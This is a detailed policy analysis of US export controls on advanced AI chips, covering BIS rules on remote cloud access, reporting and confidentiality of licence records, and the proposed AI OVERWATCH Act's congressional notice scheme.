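In October 2023, BIS prohibited unlicensed exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The National Law Review points out that this rule did not expressly cover a data centre abroad that rented its chips to such a company. In May 2025, when BIS gave up the diffusion framework, it warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited military use, according to Mondaq. This warning is much less useful for counting transfers than a duty to report them would be.

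The end of the framework also left it unclear whether exporters needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese companies for their own sites abroad. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance that they did, even when the buyer was outside China. It was unclear how many chips had gone to these buyers in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Exporters who thought they needed no licence would not have applied for one, so BIS's licence files can't be used to count these chips. Data centres did not have to stop using the chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

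The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to ask about remote users in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviews certain chip exports. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located, or have parent companies, in China, Russia or six other places. They must also verify restrictions on renting, including limits on the transfer of model weights. If this is right, a licence file for chips may contain information about who will use them remotely and what those users may do with weights. But the file would list the users an exporter expected when it applied, and customers can change.

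The November 2026 rule deals directly with rented computing. The summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms the main point of the press reports, that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese and certain other companies. The bureau does not prohibit all such rentals, and it reviews applications case by case.

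The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was unusually open about who was responsible for this rule. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The press release doesn't explain any such disagreement.

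The control applies when the combined score of the chips a company rents exceeds 12,000,000 units. Each chip's score is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the number of bits in each operation. The National Law Review estimates that 574 of AMD's MI325X chips would exceed the threshold, as would 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. As chips improve, a company can rent fewer of them before the control applies.

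BIS adds together the chips in data centres that operate as one pool over a network, so an operator can't avoid the control by splitting a linked system between buildings. It seems a Chinese company could still rent from several unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at each. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and how BIS adds up capacity.

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule, saying that the words "for an entity" had always covered a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advised companies that had broken the rule under this reading to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Such reports could give BIS a detailed history of past rentals. However, Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about earlier rentals contestable, and companies that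 think they complied have little reason to report themselves.

### What the November rule makes companies report

The rule creates or extends four kinds of records:

| Record | Who prepares it | What it covers | When BIS gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly report | Suppliers of chips to US-headquartered recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Each transaction that uses the exemption for these recipients | By the first business day of the next month |
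| Licence application | Companies that need permission to supply chips, or data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold | The proposed transfer or continued service | Before the transfer, or within 90 days of 19 November for existing services |
| Exemption report | Companies that use the exemption for recommender systems | Chips used only to rank or suggest products and content | As a condition of using the exemption |
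| Customer checks | Data centres, with the exporter obtaining the information | Who owns or controls the data centre's customers | When BIS asks for it |

The monthly report is the most detailed of these for counting chips. It must include the parties to the transaction, their ultimate parent companies, the destination and any additional end users. It must also give the product, its control-list number, its computing power, the quantity and the date, as the National Law Review explains. The annual report to Congress on listed companies lacks the quantity. The monthly report doesn't need to include the price or the chips' serial numbers.

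The monthly reports' coverage of remote access is less certain. Suppose an American cloud company installs 10,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to 200 customers. BIS would receive the names of the supplier and the cloud company, and the number of chips. The term "additional end users" might cover the 200 customers, but a supplier could take it to mean only organisations that receive the hardware.

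Information about those customers is more likely to be in the checks that exporters must obtain from data centres. Both have a strong incentive to create these records, because if a data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a restricted use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before going ahead. The checks must also cover indirect ownership and control, so that a Chinese company can't avoid notice by renting through a subsidiary with a different name. But exporters only have to be able to provide this information to BIS, which will have to ask for it company by company if it wants a picture of the whole market.

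Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue. Their applications could give BIS a first list of the large foreign data centres that openly serve Chinese companies. The list would omit operators that stop the service before the deadline or ignore the deadline.

All of these records are confidential once BIS has them, because section 1761(h) covers reports as well as licence applications. BIS could publish the number of chips in the monthly reports for each of the five countries, or the number of data centres that applied by February, without naming a company. BIS doesn't promise either in the rule's summary. The public can at least expect some information from the comments BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027, because companies may describe their businesses when they argue for changes.

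BIS also plans to monitor whether countries tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. A government facing such measures would have no right under the confidentiality clause to see the figures behind the accusation, although BIS could choose to share some. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give its government its own figures.

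The reporting duties also differ between countries. Holland & Knight reports that the rule adds a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for certain preapproved entities, although the rule's summary mentions only the other five countries. In Japan, by contrast, a supplier to a data centre doesn't have to file the monthly report. If the data centre rents fewer chips than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS may never receive a record of the rental.

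The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The National Law Review concludes that its text doesn't cover computing power rented from them either. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H200s in Malaysia can trigger a licence requirement, but the rule doesn't require anyone to tell BIS if the company rents the same number in Virginia.

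## The case for keeping item-level records confidential

Officials and exporters argue that licence files should stay confidential because they contain information a competitor or a hostile government could use. They add that companies would tell the licensing office less if they expected the information to become public. Both arguments long predate licence requirements for AI chip sales.

### What officials and exporters fear

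In 1999 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, asked the Commerce Department for its records of export licence applications for China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia since 1995. It wanted each application's applicant, end user, value and stated use, and the advice of every department that had reviewed the application. The Commerce Department released totals and withheld much of the rest, according to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003).

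A federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Commerce Department on the confidentiality of export data, and a coalition of exporters supported the department. Kenneth Juster, who ran export controls at the time, said that disclosure could help countries or terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and could "damage the competitiveness of U.S. business". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Welcomes Court Decision on Export Data Confidentiality* (2003) added that confidentiality encourages exporters to be forthcoming, which helps officials make well-informed decisions.

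Few companies sell AI chips and few can afford to buy them in large numbers, so the details of a single sale could help a competitor. If AMD knew how many chips Nvidia was selling to a Chinese customer, and at what price, it could make that customer a slightly better offer. Licence files also cover more than the sale in question. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's guide to the January 2026 rule, explains that an applicant must tell BIS how many units of the same product it has shipped for use in the United States. Publishing the whole file would therefore reveal Nvidia's sales at home as well as in China.

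Confidentiality probably does more to encourage candour when companies can choose whether to share information. A company that needs a licence has to apply for one, and its application is unlikely to succeed if it leaves out required information. But an exporter can choose whether to ask BIS if a product needs a licence, or to report itself after discovering that it broke the rules. In November 2026, BIS wanted companies to report themselves if they had wrongly supplied data centres used by Chinese companies. Many would hesitate if they expected the government to publish their reports.

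Even the confidential annual report to Congress could cause some of these problems, according to Luciano Racco of Foley Hoag, the trade lawyer who expected it to make exporters more cautious. He told Export Compliance Daily that lawmakers might open inquiries into companies named in the report. If it leaked, a company could sue, but "the damage at that point has already been done", he said. He also expected BIS to take longer over applications the report covers. Still, the public doesn't necessarily lose when a company decides not to apply, because Congress might have wanted to prevent some of the abandoned sales.

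Publication could also warn people under investigation. Suppose BIS refuses a licence because it suspects that the buyer is a front for smugglers. If the refusal is public, the smugglers can set up another company at a new address before officials visit the old one. The U.S. Code limits sharing even within government. Officials must share information relevant to enforcement with other departments, but only as far as this is consistent with protecting sources and methods.

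Disclosure could also harm other governments. A Gulf state that agreed to keep Chinese engineers out of a data centre in return for American chips might not want Beijing to know about that condition. Both sides could also find it harder to change the terms later if voters had read the first version. These concerns are presumably one reason the US confidentiality clause covers information connected with international agreements.

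Records that name the site receiving the chips would show where a country keeps its largest computing clusters. A rival could use them to choose targets for spies, saboteurs or, in a war, missiles. Juster was talking about weapons of mass destruction, so this extends his argument to data centres.

BIS made a different objection in October 2021, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on suppliers to Huawei and SMIC. According to BNN Bloomberg, BIS said that "an arbitrary snapshot in time risks politicizing the licensing process" and misrepresenting the security decisions of four departments. This objection is about the public misunderstanding the records rather than rivals learning from them.

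### Motives that nobody states

Governments and companies may have other reasons for confidentiality that they don't give in public. The motives below are inferences from who stands to gain.

An exporting government can say that the law prevents disclosure. After Reuters reported in August 2021 that the US had approved sales of car chips to Huawei, Euronews (2021) repeated a Commerce spokesperson's explanation that the department may not disclose approvals or denials. That restriction applies to the officials who handle applications, but the Secretary can make exceptions, so the department is partly choosing not to disclose.

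One likely motive for confidentiality is to avoid a fight with the legislature before a sale goes through. Lawmakers who want to stop a chip sale can hold hearings, put pressure on officials or try to pass a law, all of which work better before the chips have left. Newsmax reported that Warren and Meeks asked for a briefing, ahead of any H200 approvals, on the chips' military potential and the reaction of allies. Giving them this material would help the administration's opponents prepare.

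Governments may also want to use licences as leverage in negotiations. Tom's Hardware expected access to AI chips to come up at a planned meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping. If licences are confidential, the administration can speed up or delay them during talks without having to explain itself at home. However, Beijing can ask Chinese buyers whether their suppliers have received licences, so confidentiality hides little from it. Confidentiality would be more useful against third countries, which might demand the same terms. Delays can also be administrative; the same article blamed slow processing at BIS, which had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff.

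Exporting firms say they want to protect commercial secrets, but they may also want to avoid hearings and bad press. A sale to a company that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military is embarrassing even if it was legal. Nvidia has told investors about its H200 sales, so it doesn't object to all disclosure, but it presumably prefers to decide what to disclose and when.

An importing state seldom has to explain its position on confidentiality, because another government holds the licence records. China probably wants them kept confidential because its government did not allow H200 sales until mid-2026, and a list of what Chinese companies had applied to buy would show how much they still wanted American chips. A Gulf state might worry more about its neighbours learning the size of its computing programme.

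A transit state, through which chips pass on their way elsewhere, risks punishment. The Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened trade measures against countries that tolerate evasion, and it may also downgrade their export-control status. Detailed records of chips arriving and leaving could provide the evidence for these penalties. The same records could clear a country whose chips are all where they should be, so a government that has checked its data centres and accounted for its chips has a reason to publish. A government that has never checked doesn't know whether publishing would help or hurt it.

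### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

Political scientists have described the fear of exposing strategic sites in more general terms. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that although an arms race costs both sides a great deal, states seldom agree to limit their weapons because the information that proves a state is keeping its promise can also make that state easier to attack.

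In Coe and Vaynman's model, State A makes concessions to State B in return for B's promise not to arm. B can break the promise secretly, and A has some chance of detecting this. An agreement has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that A's chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to deter B from cheating. The security requirement is that what A learns must not improve its military prospects so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Greater openness helps meet the first requirement but can make the second harder to meet.

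An invented example with AI chips shows how this works. It leaves out the later rounds of bargaining in the full model. B promises not to build a secret military computing cluster. If it builds one and A doesn't notice, B gains 60 points. If A notices, B loses 40. For a detection probability of *p*, B's expected gain from cheating is:

60 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* = 60 − 100*p*

Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once A has more than a 60% chance of detecting it. The agreement is worth 20 points to A, so A will keep it as long as attacking would gain A less than 20.

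| What B discloses | A's chance of detecting a violation | B's expected gain from cheating | A's gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of chips in the country | 30% | 30 | 5 |
| Number of chips in each city | 70% | −10 | 15 |
| Every site, with its layout and power supply | 95% | −35 | 40 |

The agreement can survive only if B discloses figures for each city, because B will cheat if it discloses only a national total, and A will attack if B discloses every site. If B keeps its chips close to secret military facilities, so that the city figures raise A's gain from attacking to 25, no level of disclosure in the table would preserve the agreement. But if A's satellites already gave it a 65% chance of detecting a violation, B wouldn't need to disclose anything.

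Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections it allowed never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which each side could count through espionage without inspectors. These cases show that states have acted on the fear in important negotiations. They are less useful for estimating how often it prevents an agreement, because Coe and Vaynman chose them to test the theory.

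Coe and Vaynman expect a capability that resembles civilian equipment to need closer inspection. AI chips have this problem, since a company could use the same H200 to recommend films or to help design a weapon. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the problem for technology in general. But inspecting chips may expose fewer military secrets than inspecting an army base would, because many chips sit in commercial data centres.

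The theory gives only limited support for keeping US licence records for China confidential. When BIS licenses chips for a Chinese company, the US government already has the buyer's name and whatever the application says about the destination. The American armed forces would learn nothing new if BIS published these details, though some other rival of China might. The argument is stronger for chips in friendly countries. If BIS published the address of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, China and Iran might learn something the US government already knew.

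### Sharing secrets with someone who can keep them

A state may have information that would show whether someone has broken an international rule, but publishing it would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm the state or its companies. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this harm an "adaptation cost" in a draft chapter of their *Secrets in Global Governance*. If a government publishes an intercepted phone call, for example, the people it was listening to will find another way to talk. If it publishes a manufacturer's costs, a competitor can work out how low to bid.

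South Korea refused to provide details of its companies' input costs in a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, saying that disclosure would put the companies at a disadvantage. The EU couldn't tell whether South Korea was protecting legitimate business secrets or hiding evidence that it had broken the rules. Governments that withhold chip records can expect the same suspicion.

Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can help if it receives the details in confidence, checks them and publishes its conclusions. It needs secure storage and a reputation for impartiality, but not perfect secrecy. An official at one organisation accepted that a few states known for hacking could read some of its files, but the system kept the files from most others. Their book's evidence includes interviews and data on 106 organisations, according to Ethics & International Affairs'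 *Spring 2021 (35.1) Review* (2021).

Such arrangements leave a lot of power with the states that supply the information. A state can hand over evidence against an opponent and withhold evidence against a friend, and the organisation may never find out.

This theory supports withholding item-level records from the public, but it also supports giving them to somebody who can check them. Carnegie and Carson are sceptical of governments that release only their conclusions, because the government usually has an interest in the result and nobody can check whether the conclusions are right. The Commerce Department has the same problem when it approves a chip sale and then tells the public that the sale is safe.

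### What followed earlier releases

The Commerce Department has won several court cases over licence records, but the rulings are little evidence of actual harm from disclosure. The Ninth Circuit (1987), an appeals court in the western United States, let the department withhold even the names of companies licensed to export to the Soviet Union. In the Wisconsin Project's case, the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the protection for licence records had lapsed along with the export statute. It considered whether Congress had recognised dangers in releasing such information, so the department didn't need to prove that releasing these particular records would do damage. One of the three judges dissented. In 2013, a district court instead ordered the release of licence records to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The department appealed, as the U.S. Department of Justice's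 *Brief for Defendant-Appellant* (2013) explains.

The House committee's releases are more informative. If publication frightened exporters, applications should have fallen after October 2021. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 301 licences for suppliers to Huawei and SMIC. It also denied three applications and returned 65 without action, according to Export Compliance Daily (2021). That makes 369 in about half a year, or just over 60 a month. The 242 applications to supply Chinese companies on the Entity List in the first three months of 2022 average about 80 a month.

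This makes a general collapse in applications unlikely. It doesn't rule out some effect from publication, because the later figure covers many more companies than Huawei and SMIC, and exporters may have filed some of the applications before the release. The government did revoke eight licences for Huawei's suppliers in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Political pressure may have contributed to that decision, but it came more than two years after the committee published its figures.

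Publication also doesn't seem to explain why BIS was slow to give Congress more records. *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (McCaul, 2023) lists a November 2020 request from the committee for regular licensing data on all Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS sent data on Huawei and SMIC in May 2021, five months before the committee published anything, and by January 2023 had sent nothing more in response to that request.

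The November 2026 release is a better test of commercial harm because it names customers. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that Nvidia had approval to ship 24,780 chips to one company in the Didi group and AMD had approval to ship 75,000 to another. Each seller can now see what the other hoped to sell. In replies reported by Outlook India, Nvidia stressed the strict conditions on its licences and AMD said it complied with the law, and neither complained of losing business. But Nvidia had already stopped shipping H200s to China, so the release exposed sales it was no longer making. It is also too early to know whether exporters will become less open with BIS.

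Competitors may have known some of this already. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's first shipments of H200s to China would total about 40,000 to 80,000 chips, citing people familiar with the plan. By Carnegie and Carson's reasoning, publishing information that would have leaked anyway does little extra harm.

The risk to investigations looks more serious. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said the records included requests by Nvidia to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for its sales. If the records name these intermediaries and investigators were watching any of them, the release warned those companies. The damage might become visible only months later, if the companies closed and officials had to drop a case. There is less sign of this kind of harm in 2021, when BIS's objections in the press concerned politics and misunderstanding.

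These releases all concern sales to a rival, so they don't show whether the fears about partner governments are justified. They are also weak evidence on whether disclosure exposes strategic sites to attack, because disclosing that Alibaba may buy 75,000 chips doesn't reveal which of its data centres will house them.

BIS's complaint that licence approvals are misunderstood has the most support, since an approved licence does not always lead to a sale. According to Asia Times, the Commerce Department said in 2021 that exporters use only about half of all licences, though these may not account for half of the approved value. But the best way to correct this misunderstanding is to disclose more, by publishing shipment figures.

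To measure commercial harm properly, researchers would have to compare companies named in a release with similar companies that weren't, and see whether the named companies lost customers, cut their prices or applied for fewer licences. The statements by officials and lawyers described above are predictions, and the fact that exporters kept applying after 2021 is only a rough check on them.

### Delay, value bands and removed names

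A government could reduce several of these harms without withholding the whole record. Delaying publication would help most with commercial secrets. Carnegie and Carson observe that companies and governments may be comfortable releasing information once it is dated. Chips age quickly, and the price a customer paid for an H200 three years ago would be a poor guide to Nvidia's next offer. A government could also withhold records connected with an investigation until the case closes, as BIS already does when it publishes details of completed cases.

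It would be safer to count the delay from the last shipment or the licence's expiry than from the date of approval. Most US licences last about four years, so a two-year delay that began at approval could end while the exporter was still shipping. Delay protects strategic sites much less, since a data centre may stay at the same address for decades. Delay also prevents the public from objecting before a sale goes through, when an objection may be most useful.

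Reporting values in bands can hide prices. If a record shows 5,000 chips worth $125 million, a competitor can work out that the buyer paid $25,000 a chip. If it shows 5,000 chips worth between $100 million and $250 million, the price could be anything from $20,000 to $50,000 a chip. A competitor would learn little from that, but a journalist could still see that the sale was large. The quantity would still be public, though, and some exporters regard their volumes as secret too.

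Removing names works less well in such a small market. Deleting Nvidia's name from an entry that mentions the H200 is pointless, because no other company makes that chip. Removing the buyer's name would protect the relationship between buyer and seller, but it would also prevent readers from checking whether the buyer has military links. For strategic sites, a government could publish the buyer's name and the country but leave out the address.

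Congress could also drop the blanket rule and rely on the Freedom of Information Act's existing exemption for confidential commercial information. The law firm Kelley Drye reports that the D.C. Circuit has used that exemption to protect data on primate imports, so trade records can qualify without a special statute. A House committee favoured something close to this in 1977. It refused the department's request for a blanket exemption because it thought that the existing exemptions, together with the narrower export clause of the time, protected anything "legitimately confidential". Under this approach, exporters would have to justify secrecy for particular details. This would mean more work for an office that has been losing staff, although it would review only the records that somebody requested.

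## The case for confidential reports to legislatures

A government can show a licence file to elected legislators without revealing it to the exporter's competitors. Supporters of this arrangement accept that publication could reveal prices or warn smugglers. But they don't think the officials who approve a sale should be the only ones who can check it, so they want a few legislators to see every sensitive licence, preferably before the chips leave the country.

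US congressional committees can already demand licence records under section 1761(h), and Public Law 119-34 gives them an annual report on some listed companies. But they often learn about a sale only after officials have approved it. Advance notice would let them object while the government could still refuse the licence.

### How Congress reviews arms sales

The model for this idea is section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act, which requires the president to notify Congress before the government sells major arms abroad or licenses a company to sell them. For many years the usual thresholds were $14 million for major military equipment and $50 million for other military goods and services, with higher ones for NATO members and a few other close allies.

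A notice lists the buyer, items, quantity and price. Congress then has 30 days to object, or 15 if the buyer is one of those allies. To block the sale, both chambers must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

As of 2025, Congress had never blocked an arms sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto of a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but it couldn't override President Trump's vetoes. His administration had declared an emergency, which let it skip the Act's waiting period.

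The number of blocked sales probably understates Congress's influence. The State Department has usually shown planned sales to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees before sending a formal notice, and an objection at that stage can delay a sale or change its terms. An administration that expects objections may also not propose the sale.

Arms-sale notices are mostly public because the Arms Export Control Act requires the government to publish their unclassified text. A journalist can read how many missiles a country wants to buy and roughly what they will cost. Supporters of confidential notices for chips have therefore copied the waiting period in section 36 but not the publication requirement.

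### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would give the committees

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require advance notice for AI chips. Rep. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, leads the House version. He offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains its full terms at that point.

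Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before licensing AI chips for China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The Secretary of State could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. The duty depends on ownership as well as location, so it would cover a data centre in Malaysia with a Chinese parent company, but not one that a Malaysian company owns and rents to Chinese customers.

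The text divides chips into two tiers. "Covered" chips need a licence and a notice. They include data-centre chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and some less powerful chips with high density or fast memory. Commerce would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" chips. These include any data-centre chip scoring 21,000 or more, and less powerful chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and pass lower thresholds.

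The chip counts that commentators gave for the November 2026 rule imply scores of about 16,000 for Nvidia's H200 and 20,900 for AMD's MI325X. Both are below the 21,000 limit, while Nvidia's B300 is above it at about 54,000. Congress would therefore receive notices about the kinds of chips that Commerce approved for China in the six months to May 2026, and newer chips could not be sold there.

Commerce would send each notice to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, with copies of the application and the proposed licence. The notice would have to include:

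- the quantity and technical specifications of the chips
- the end user or final recipient
- all the licence conditions
- certifications that the sale won't harm national security, the defence industry, the supply of chips to American buyers or the US lead in computing power
- a certification that enforceable safeguards will keep the buyer from supporting the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern
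- the analyses behind these certifications
- a technical assessment of how the sale would affect US leadership in AI, with a separate assessment by the Director of National Intelligence where applicable

Unlike section 36, the June text has no minimum value, so even a small order would need a notice. Commerce also couldn't issue a general licence to cover many sales at once. The notices would show the number of chips, which the annual report under Public Law 119-34 does not.

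The certification about the buyer's military links could be the hardest to make. Commerce would have to certify that the US government has no information indicating that the buyer has supported, or will support, the military of a country of concern. Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so Commerce would have had to refuse the licence or explain to the committees why the listing didn't count as such information.

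The notices would stop when Commerce issues the licence. The June text does not require Commerce to tell the committees how many chips the exporter shipped or whether the buyer kept to the conditions, so a committee that wanted to know would have to ask.

### Thirty days to object

Commerce couldn't issue a licence until 30 days after the committees received the notice. The wait would be 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, a period that usually includes a congressional recess.

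Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution, as with arms sales. But the resolution would have to become law within 30 days, and the president can take ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. To allow for that, both chambers would have to pass it in less than three weeks, and any vote to override a veto would also have to fit within the 30 days. The June text also lacks the fast-track Senate procedure that Section 36 provides for resolutions on arms sales.

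The longer summer wait doesn't solve this problem, because the June text extends the notice period but leaves the deadline for a resolution at 30 days. If Commerce sent a notice on 1 August, it couldn't issue the licence before 30 September, but a resolution would have to become law before 31 August. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against the sale in September, as it can now.

The bill's other clauses would restrict sales much more. They would cancel every existing licence for covered chips going to buyers from countries of concern. Commerce would also have to refuse new applications until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The June text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could largely decide how long this ban lasted.

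### Exports to friendly countries

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Senate bill, says the bill would speed up exports to allies for trusted American companies. Under the June text for the House, these companies could send covered chips abroad without the usual licences if they or their subsidiaries kept ownership and control. The exemption would cover most of the world but not Hong Kong, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo.

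To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, check its customers, and keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. Investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10% of the company. Companies based in allied countries wouldn't qualify, although Commerce would have to consider extending the exemption to some of them.

This exemption would reduce what Congress can see. If an American cloud company sent 50,000 chips to its own data centre in the United Arab Emirates, it might not need to apply for a licence, so a committee would have no application to request. The company would have to undergo an annual audit or attest that it met the rules, but the text doesn't require anyone to send the results to Congress.

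Governments can also remove licence requirements without a new law. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren complained that BIS had given G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, licence-free access to advanced chips. A legislature that wants to follow such transfers needs reports on shipments that are exempt from licensing as well as on licensed ones.

### From the committee vote to the defence bill

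The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Neither opponent, Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, explained his vote at the meeting, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

Members agreed much more about reviewing sales than about which sales to allow. The committee voted along party lines to reject an amendment stating that H200 sales to China endanger national security. Rep. Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, would have preferred a direct ban on those sales, but he supported the bill because it would delay them and let Congress review them.

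Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a Senate version on 30 April, as the U.S. Senate's *S. 4456* (2026) records. Sponsors often try to attach their bills to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In 2025 this failed for the GAIN AI Act, a related bill that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the Senate had passed the Act, but that it was dropped from the defence bill amid White House opposition.

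The AI OVERWATCH Act got further. According to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs*, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass it and two related bills in November 2026, after reports of a suspected Chinese intelligence operation aimed at Nvidia's chief executive. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to include all three in the final defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected to release the package within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package, so the Act wasn't yet law in early December.

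The negotiators had made few changes, according to people familiar with the talks, but some terms differed. In January the committee had approved a ban of at least two years on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The December version set the minimum at 18 months and included provisions against Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

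### What lawmakers asked for and what they got

If the executive has no duty to notify them, committees depend on requesting information. Meeks and Warren demanded the H200 records on 22 December 2025. According to Meeks's office, they argued in their letter that approving the sales would conflict with the Export Control Reform Act's policy of restricting items that would add significantly to another country's military potential. They also noted that the Justice Department had recently called the H200 "integral to modern military applications".

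In January the department published its new policy for reviewing H200 sales, but a general policy doesn't replace the applications and the evidence behind each decision. It is not publicly known whether the department met the lawmakers' January deadline, told them of each approval within 48 hours as they had asked, or briefed them first.

In March 2026 Warren joined the Republican senator Jim Banks in asking Commerce to reconsider Nvidia's licences for China and carry out a full national security review. By early November, more than a week before the House committee released its records, they were saying publicly that Nvidia had since received approval to export hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China. The senators may have seen confidential records or relied on press reports, but they gave only a rough number in public.

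In a letter of 29 July, Warren asked Commerce further questions about delays, staffing and the Entity List, and gave it two weeks to answer. She asked whether the head of BIS was personally reviewing applications and whether the committees that settle disagreements between departments were meeting regularly. Legislators couldn't answer these questions from a complete set of licences, so advance notice of each sale can't replace other kinds of oversight.

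Commerce officials answered some questions in person, though not always precisely. In July, the head of BIS told the House committee that very few H200s had shipped, which could have meant a hundred chips or several thousand.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published detailed records on 19 November. They run to May 2026, so the committee couldn't have had the complete set before then. It didn't say in its announcement when Commerce supplied the records or who had requested them. The release therefore shows that a committee can get item-level data, but not that it can get the data before a sale goes ahead.

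### Delay and lost sales

Exporters could lose customers while Congress reviews their applications. A notice under the June text must include the final conditions and certifications, so the 30-day wait would come near the end of BIS's own review. Added to the 2025 average of 62 days, it would bring the total to about 92 days, or 122 in summer. Both totals exceed the 90 days the law normally allows.

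Rep. Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, suggested moving the review to the start of the process so that it wouldn't hold up chip production. This would save time, but the committees would have to judge a sale before anyone had written the licence conditions or the security analysis. A compromise would be to send the committees the application at once and the analysis when it is ready.

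The extra month may do little harm to sales of chips to China, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Warren's July letter also describes American companies losing business because of the existing backlog, which congressional notice did not cause. Adding staff at BIS might save exporters more time than dropping the review.

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) argues more broadly that export restrictions lead to lost sales for American companies. Its author, a former congressman, voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and he expects more restrictions on chips to help Chinese suppliers in the same way. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

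The satellite case is a better argument against broad licensing than against telling Congress about licences. The 1998 change also affected buyers from friendly countries, while the notices in the June text concern only buyers from a few rival countries. But the bill combines the notices with outright bans, and the bans could push Chinese customers towards Huawei. A legislature worried about this could adopt the notices alone.

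### Who should decide

The activist Laura Loomer argued that the bill would take control of chip exports away from President Trump and let a Democratic House approve sales to China. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post making a similar complaint about the president's authority. Mast dismissed Loomer's criticism as Nvidia's lobbying talking points.

Her claim about approving sales doesn't fit the June text. A joint resolution could prohibit a sale but couldn't authorise one that Commerce had refused. It would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats that month. With every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

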